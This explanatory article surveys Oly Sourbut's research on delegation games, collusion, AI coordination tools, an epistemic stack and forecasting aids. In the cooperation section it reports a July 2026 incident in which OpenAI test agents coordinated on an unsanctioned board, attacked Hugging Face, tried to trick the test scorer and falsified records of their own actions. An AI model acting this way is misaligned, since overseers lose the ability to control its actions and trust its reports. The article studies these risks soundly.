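To check the bounds, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes, found the outcomes consistent with the chosen levels of capability, and recorded the principals' average welfare. Welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. The general pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

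The payoffs were random and no AI system played, so these experiments test the mathematics rather than how real agents behave. The greater importance of alignment may also be due to the games' size.

Another set of experiments, on 100 random games of various sizes, tested how well one could estimate the measures from limited observations. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. A sample of outcomes with everyone's payoffs is enough to compare preferences. Judging capability requires seeing the agents act both alone and together, and knowing what they could have done instead, which agents of fixed ability may never show. Even then, the paper's method gives only upper limits on capability.

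Even the payoffs may be hard to obtain in practice. Sourbut notes in the post that nobody has direct access to the utility function of a system built on a large neural network, and that some systems may not have one in any useful sense. The possible outcomes may be unknown or too numerous to list. Without knowing the best possible outcome, one can calculate only a lower bound on regret. The results also depend on the choice of distance measure and welfare weights.

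In this simple model, each principal has exactly one agent, principals take no actions of their own, and the population is fixed. Only the principals' welfare counts as important in itself, and Sourbut says that anyone who thinks the agents matter too would need to change the weights.

### Cooperation and collusion

A coalition can cooperate to benefit itself at the expense of everyone else. Sourbut calls this collusion and warns that it relies on basically the same abilities and infrastructure as cooperation. He jokes that the hunters' teamwork would have looked like collusion to the mammoth. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion alongside miscoordination and conflict, and includes a case study of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations.

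The measures distinguish the two only if the game includes everyone affected. Suppose two sellers' pricing agents stop competing, which raises each seller's profit from 3 to 4 and costs their customers 5. If the game includes only the sellers, the measures show a gain of 2 and an improvement in collective capability. Adding the customers turns this into a net loss of 3.

Better cooperation among agents can hurt their principals. If the two passengers are friends, they might each value travelling along the motorway together at 5 and any other outcome at 0. Cars that fail to cooperate both take the motorway, so each friend gets 5, but if the cars learn to split up, each friend gets 0. This is consistent with the theorem, because misaligned agents make the limit on regret high enough to permit the loss. Increasing collective capability is therefore safe only if the agents are already well aligned.

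In July 2026, AI agents cooperated without approval during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

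The investigation, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also published, describes conventions much like those that support human cooperation. Agents claimed ownership of shared work, asked others to hold off, vetoed plans and eventually signed messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. The investigators think the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have. Coordination sometimes broke down. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

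These findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

The 2024 paper predates the incident, and METR does not use the paper's terms, so applying them to the incident is an extrapolation. The agents had a common goal and considerable collective capability, but they were poorly aligned with OpenAI. This resembles the case of the two friends, in which better coordination makes the principals worse off. The resemblance is loose because a single company launched all the agents, whereas in the paper each agent has its own principal. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI's agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they readily helped one another. The investigators did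 not test this.

### Tools for negotiating and checking agreements

If the same abilities serve both cooperation and collusion, developers have to consider whom each tool will help. Sourbut, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar take up this problem in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (April 2026), one of several design sketches from the research organisation Forethought. By "defense-favoured" they mean versions of a technology chosen with possible harms in mind. They name price-fixing and coup plots among the possible abuses, and they do not claim that coordination tools are safe in general.

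In one proposal, *automated negotiation*, each person has an AI delegate that reads the background documents, asks about the most important uncertainties and learns what the person wants. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which hears private information from each side without passing it on. The mediator looks for a deal that all sides would like, and each delegate takes the deal back to its person and explains the trade-offs. If a delegate can't confidently answer an important question, it asks the person it represents.

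The mediator cannot fully remove the incentive to lie. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, in general no voluntary, unsubsidised scheme can both make honesty the best policy and complete every worthwhile trade. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best scheme completes a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 0.25 more than the seller does, and it captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. The sketch allows for this kind of limit, and its goal is systems in which lying rarely helps the liar or is hard to do well.

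People may also have reason to mislead their own delegates. Delegation games leave this out because the principals in them take no actions. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) analyses games in which each principal chooses what to report to a proxy. The most a principal can gain by lying is the difference in payoff between the proxy's action after an honest report and the best action that any report could make it take. In 60,000 random games, this difference averaged 1.17, while the difference between the action after an honest report and the best action overall averaged 1.64. A delegate with a narrow range of responses therefore gives its principal less reason to lie, though it may also serve the principal less well.

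Forethought also describes *confidential monitoring*, which would let organisation A, without revealing its secrets, prove to organisation B that it is keeping an agreement. The two jointly appoint an AI auditor and specify the questions it should answer. The auditor examines A's data and asks for anything that seems missing. It then tells both sides its conclusions and how confident it is that nobody withheld or distorted the evidence. The operator then deletes A's data from the auditor's servers. Early uses might include financial audits and supply chains, and later uses might include international agreements that are now too hard to verify.

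The authors consider this one of the harder tools to build, because the most valuable uses need very high reliability. Fabricated evidence is an obvious weakness. In the July incident, about 7 per cent of the agent transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions, although all the cases they found were small tests. An auditor would have to investigate instead of accepting whatever files it received. Confidential monitoring could also help cartel members, who often secretly cheat on one another, check that everyone is keeping to the agreed price.

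*Structured transparency* works similarly but reports to a wider audience. An AI system compares a public institution's statements with its internal records inside a secure environment and passes serious discrepancies to human reviewers. It releases its findings but not the underlying data. One example is the British Post Office, where faults in the Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions that such checks might have prevented. An institution could still tamper with its records to hide something, and a false alarm could damage innocent people's reputations.

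Of the three tools, structured transparency seems the most likely to favour broad cooperation, because it gives the public information that a small group might want to hide. Negotiation and confidential monitoring help whoever uses them. Whether they serve the public depends on who has access, whether outsiders can see that an agreement exists, and whether the people it affects have a say.

The authors argue that these tools are worth working on despite the risks because the benefits are very large, companies will probably build them anyway with less care, and some applications, such as openly conducted group facilitation, have little potential for misuse. The argument that others will build them supports steering the technology more than speeding it up. The authors say they are not yet confident which parts of the field are best and have seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

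Readers of the sketch also warned that a misaligned or hacked AI system that handled many people's negotiations and audits would have great power over all of them. One reply was to run older, cheaper models in parallel and investigate any disagreement. That would help less if the models missed the same problems or, like the agents in July, cooperated with one another.

Adoption may also favour narrow interests. Businesses have commercial reasons to pay for faster negotiation, while the benefits of monitoring and transparency are spread across society. The authors expect expensive tools may, by default, help wealthy users first. They see a case for government and philanthropic funding of tools that serve large groups.

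## AI tools for shared knowledge and better decisions

People who disagree about the facts will struggle to reach a deal, however good their negotiating tools. In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Ben Goldhaber and Sourbut propose a remedy they call a full *epistemic stack*, layered infrastructure that records where claims come from, how people dispute them and how far to trust them. Goldhaber was then Sourbut's colleague at FLF, and both wrote in a personal capacity. Goldhaber says Sourbut did most of the writing.

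With such a stack, someone reading a news story or a chatbot's answer could trace each claim back to the original data and see the main counterarguments. Goldhaber and Sourbut expect most people would rarely bother. They think discussion would become more honest anyway, because everyone would know that anyone's AI assistant could check a claim.

### The layers of the stack

*Ingestion* collects observations and documents, and records who produced them and how. How much proof a reader needs depends on the stakes. A stranger's word is usually enough for a question about Hawaii's climate, but for something more serious a reader may want a source with a reputation to lose, or a cryptographic guarantee. Goldhaber and Sourbut do not want every device to identify itself, and they see no need for a central organisation to store everything.

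*Inference structure* records how somebody got from the evidence to a claim. Even in academic work, the citation for a single sentence may point to a whole book. The stack would link individual claims to specific pieces of evidence, so that others could repeat or refute the reasoning. Language models could add many of these links to existing documents.

*Discourse structure* records how people responded to the claim, including objections, replies and rival explanations. At its best, Wikipedia does this, but it is slow to update and gives every reader the same article. In the stack, people could add entries but not delete them, so if a company dismissed a critic's study as irrelevant, the study would stay in the record. People who disagree about the conclusion might still agree on what the positions are and where each is weakest.

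*Assessment* is when a reader, or software acting for the reader, decides what to believe. Goldhaber and Sourbut leave this to the user. They describe trust as "late-binding", a programming term for settling something when a program runs instead of when someone writes it. They think some earlier tools failed to spread because they required explicit probabilities or fixed rules, which do not match how people reason.

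Explicit probabilities can do little to settle a dispute, as the debate over the origin of COVID-19 shows. *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, June 2026) reports that six independent analyses applied probability theory to the same evidence and reached results spanning 23 orders of magnitude. This example also counts against late-binding trust, since people who share all their evidence can still reach very different conclusions. Goldhaber and Sourbut concede that a cult could probably run its own stack, but they reply that this would be inconvenient and that a shared record would still help wherever people are less hostile to one another.

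### One news claim, layer by layer

Suppose a local news site reports that new speed cameras have cut deaths on a city's ring road by 40 per cent. The ingestion layer stores the article, the council's press release and the police crash records, each with its author and date. The inference layer traces the figure from the article through the press release to the records, which show 10 deaths in the year before the cameras and 6 in the year after.

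The records also show an average of 7 deaths a year over the previous decade, so the council installed the cameras after an unusually bad year. Deaths fell by about 14 per cent from that average, and chance alone often moves a count of that size by two or three. The discourse layer links the claim to this objection, to a report that roadworks had diverted traffic, and to studies of cameras on other roads. At the assessment layer, one resident may conclude that the local figures don't show whether the cameras work, while a road engineer who trusts the other studies may still favour them.

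Each layer can fail. An AI model looking for evidence may invent a study. A second program can catch this by trying to open the study, but it must read much more carefully to notice that a real study reached a different conclusion from the one claimed. Goldhaber and Sourbut rely on such checks, including some made by people or programs looking for faults, which is why they write that "the epistemic power is in the process, not in the AI". Readers don't have to trust the model that proposed a link if anyone can follow the link and report an error.

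If a claim depends on ten steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, all ten will be right only about 60 per cent of the time. Checkers that catch four in five errors raise this to about 90 per cent, but the gain disappears if they make the same mistakes as the model.

Bad-faith entries are harder to deal with. A camera manufacturer could add fifty entries under different names, all based on one report. It could not delete the objection about the bad year, but it could make that objection hard to find. Goldhaber and Sourbut suggest that several institutions, similar to public libraries, might each maintain a view of a topic and let outsiders endorse or criticise it. Alternatively, anyone could contribute and readers could filter the results. Libraries would bring back gatekeepers, while open contribution would require some way to detect when one person is using many accounts.

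Summaries may be the weakest point, because most readers will see nothing else. The summary "Deaths fell by 40 per cent after the cameras arrived, though critics dispute the cause" contains no false statement and cites no false source, but it leaves out the ten-year average. Goldhaber and Sourbut accept that editorial bias can return whenever somebody summarises the record. Critics could prove the omission from the full record, but only if they checked it.

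### Notes for readers

Sourbut has also co-written shorter proposals for particular tools. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), by Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut, covers collective epistemics. Hadshar joined them for the later sketches, on personal decisions and strategic awareness, and for the overview, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). They hope to encourage developers, and expect that the best real products may look quite different from the sketches.

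The collective epistemics sketch includes *community notes for everything*. On the social network X, users can write notes that add context to a misleading post, and X displays a note if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots began writing notes in late 2025, subject to the same human approval. The proposal would extend this to the whole internet. One AI system would write each note, and another would predict whether readers would find it helpful, so the note could appear before the claim spread. Readers' actual ratings would be used to check the predictions.

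Forethought estimates the cost at 1 to 10 cents per post. For a post with 10,000 readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader. A more thorough tool that flagged every misleading turn of phrase could use 3 million tokens for an hour's reading and cost between one dollar and several hundred dollars. It would make sense mainly for texts that have many readers or affect important decisions.

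The sketch treats it as established that bots can write helpful notes for at least some kinds of post, but gives no success rate. Reader approval is also an imperfect measure, because a true note may fail if one political side dislikes it, and a rating of "helpful" does not show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. If predictions partly replace ratings, the AI writers may also learn to write whatever the predictor scores highly.

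The authors expect most of the benefit to come from changed incentives. Suppose a false claim gains its author b if nobody exposes it and costs the author c if somebody does. Lying then pays whenever the chance of exposure is below

b / (b + c).

In a society where a liar would lose four times as much from exposure as they would gain from the lie, a 20 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter them. Where people care little about lies and the liar would lose only a quarter as much as they would gain, the chance has to reach 80 per cent. Better checking raises the chance of exposure, but it cannot by itself make people care when a lie is exposed.

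### Uptake and motivation

Goldhaber and Sourbut have a long list of earlier epistemic projects that were premature or overambitious and achieved little. They think the biggest challenge is plausibly getting people to use the tools, so they propose building them into products people already use, such as social media, search engines and chatbots. Forethought adds that tools used by experts can also help the public, just as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data.

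Publishers could also add this kind of information to work when they publish it. In a reply to Goldhaber and Sourbut, a commenter from Cambridge University Press wrote that the publisher was already thinking about doing this.

Tools that trace the origin of claims are especially hard to launch because they seem most useful at a large scale, so early developers learn little about which designs work. Forethought therefore suggests starting with parts that are useful by themselves, such as a button that checks whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. Goldhaber and Sourbut suggest funding the checking through philanthropy, public money, and institutions that want a particular question investigated.

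A deeper objection is that many people may not want accuracy. In a forum comment, Sourbut describes good epistemic outcomes as roughly the product of how much people try to understand clearly and how effectively they can do so. He thinks motivating people may be most of the task. If people try only a tenth of the time, even perfect tools can deliver only a tenth of the possible benefit. The two factors also affect each other, since people are more willing to check a claim when checking is easy.

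The argument from incentives only partly answers the problem. A few journalists with good tools could make a politician more careful even if most voters never used the tools. But voters would still have to care when the journalists caught the politician lying.

### Help with personal decisions

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (January 2026) proposes "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools that help people make decisions they will still endorse later. One of them, the *guardian angel*, runs in the background and watches for likely mistakes. A simple version would guard against sending angry emails. If the writer seems tired or upset, it might suggest waiting, sending a calmer version or asking a colleague to read the draft. Depending on the risk, it could do nothing, add a small mark, ask a question or give an explicit warning.

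The authors think developers could build this now, but users would find it annoying unless it were very reliable. They also warn of "fallen angels", similar systems that constrain or manipulate people's choices. A system that reads someone's messages and recognises when they are tired would be well placed to do this, and the user might not notice.

Even an assistant built to help its users could weaken the skills it replaces. The Future of Life Institute's January 2026 podcast episode *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)* has a chapter on human use and atrophy. In the sketch on personal decisions, Sourbut and his co-authors warn that handing over decisions entirely could, if taken far enough, gradually disempower humanity. They often prefer *deep briefing*, in which an AI system sets out the options, the interests of the people affected and the main uncertainties, and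 the user decides.

This leaves the choice to people but does less to maintain their skill at investigating. Someone who always receives a finished briefing gets little practice at finding and weighing evidence, and may become worse at spotting a bad briefing. Another proposal in the sketch, an AI coach that mostly asks questions and lets the user talk, seems better suited to preserving that skill. The sketch includes no tests of either proposal.

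### Forecasts and strategic awareness

Forethought's *Design sketches* (February 2026) describes *ambient superforecasting*, which would make expert-level forecasts as easy to get as search results. In the paper's example, a user asks how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns this vague question into several precise ones whose answers can be checked later. For each, it looks at how often similar things have happened, searches for other evidence and estimates a probability. It then explains how the precise questions may differ from what the user had in mind.

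Sourbut and his co-authors think a basic version is already within reach and that current AI systems are comparable to strong human forecasters. They argue that even a system much worse than the best human forecasters could be useful, because most people now rely on intuition and pundits. But it would have to fit smoothly into people's work. Forecasting also gives developers clear feedback, because they can score predictions against what happened and train systems on the results.

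However, the authors point out that past cases help least with some of the most important questions, and that language models often fail to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. The authors want developers to publish where their systems forecast well and where they forecast poorly, because people who trust the forecasts too much could make worse decisions than before.

Longer-range tools are harder to test. In the proposal for automated scenario planning, an AI "game master" judges how events unfold in hundreds of simulated futures. Any bias in the game master would affect every simulation, so agreement among them would be weak evidence. Nobody can fully check a scenario for 2030 until then, although developers can test the method on past events.

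These tools could also help people scheme against others, and the advantage might go to whoever could afford the most computing power. The authors think the overall effect will be positive, especially if access is broad, but they say this judgement is worth revisiting.

### Biased advice and worsening epistemics

AI may make public knowledge worse before any of these tools have an effect. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, writing for Forethought in April 2026, argue that AI could confuse people unintentionally and that powerful people could use it to mislead others. They think public knowledge could get better or worse, and that early differences could grow. People with good information can recognise better tools more easily, while people with distorted information may reject whatever would correct it. Cults, for example, often cut their members off from friends who question the group.

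Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar see this as a reason to start work early. It is also a reason to be careful, because a popular tool with a hidden bias could push society in the wrong direction. The developers of an AI adviser may have a commercial or political interest in what it recommends.

For this problem, the collective epistemics sketch proposes *epistemic virtue evals*, public tests of whether AI systems are honest, precise and unbiased. One method is a flip test. The tester describes the same misconduct twice, attributing it once to the model's developer and once to a rival, and checks whether the model's verdicts consistently differ. A similar test changes which answer would flatter the user. The sketch suggests varying the methods from time to time so that developers cannot simply train for the test. A flip test cannot detect a fact that the model leaves out in both versions.

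Passing the tests might not win people's trust either. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, an FLF representative said developers would partly find out as they went along, and could correct problems by changing the model or its instructions. A reader replied that half the public might see even a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. The reader proposed a new model with fully public training data. That would let outsiders look for bias, though few people could inspect the data.

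### FLF's fellowship and competition

In 2025 FLF ran a programme to turn such ideas into working tools. According to the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, fellows would receive between $25,000 and $50,000 for 12 weeks from 14 July to 3 October, and could use a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. They would build prototypes and present them to potential funders. The FLF commenter said in the same newsletter discussion that several projects were continuing, some with FLF's support, and that FLF had not decided whether to hold more fellowships. Continued funding shows that FLF finds the projects it supports promising, but it doesn't show that they improve reasoning.

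The competition that Sourbut and Jacobson announced in June 2026 addressed the stack more directly. FLF set aside about $200,000 for AI-assisted methods of building reliable knowledge bases, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and a deadline of 19 July. Entrants could work on a single component. FLF hoped to use the resulting tools itself and said good ones could influence how it directs millions of dollars a year.

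The three test cases pose different difficulties. The origin of COVID-19 is bitterly disputed, with a rich public record that includes a $100,000 debate with more than 15 hours of argument. Two expert judges decided that the virus had spread naturally from animals, but the losing side complained that the format favoured whoever had memorised more. Whether the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, could create a dangerous black hole is essentially settled, so the task is to find what the reassuring answer depends on. For the health effects of eggs, much of the work is deciding what to ask.

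Under the competition's *Judging Criteria*, an entry should give clearly better results than existing AI research tools on the same questions, preserve uncertainty, and show which evidence drives the conclusion. These criteria measure how well an entry helps people reason, but they rely on the judges' opinions because two of the three cases have no agreed answer. FLF also wanted to know whether several teams could build on one another's work. The case for a shared stack depends heavily on that, but a contest between separate entries over about six weeks tests it only weakly.
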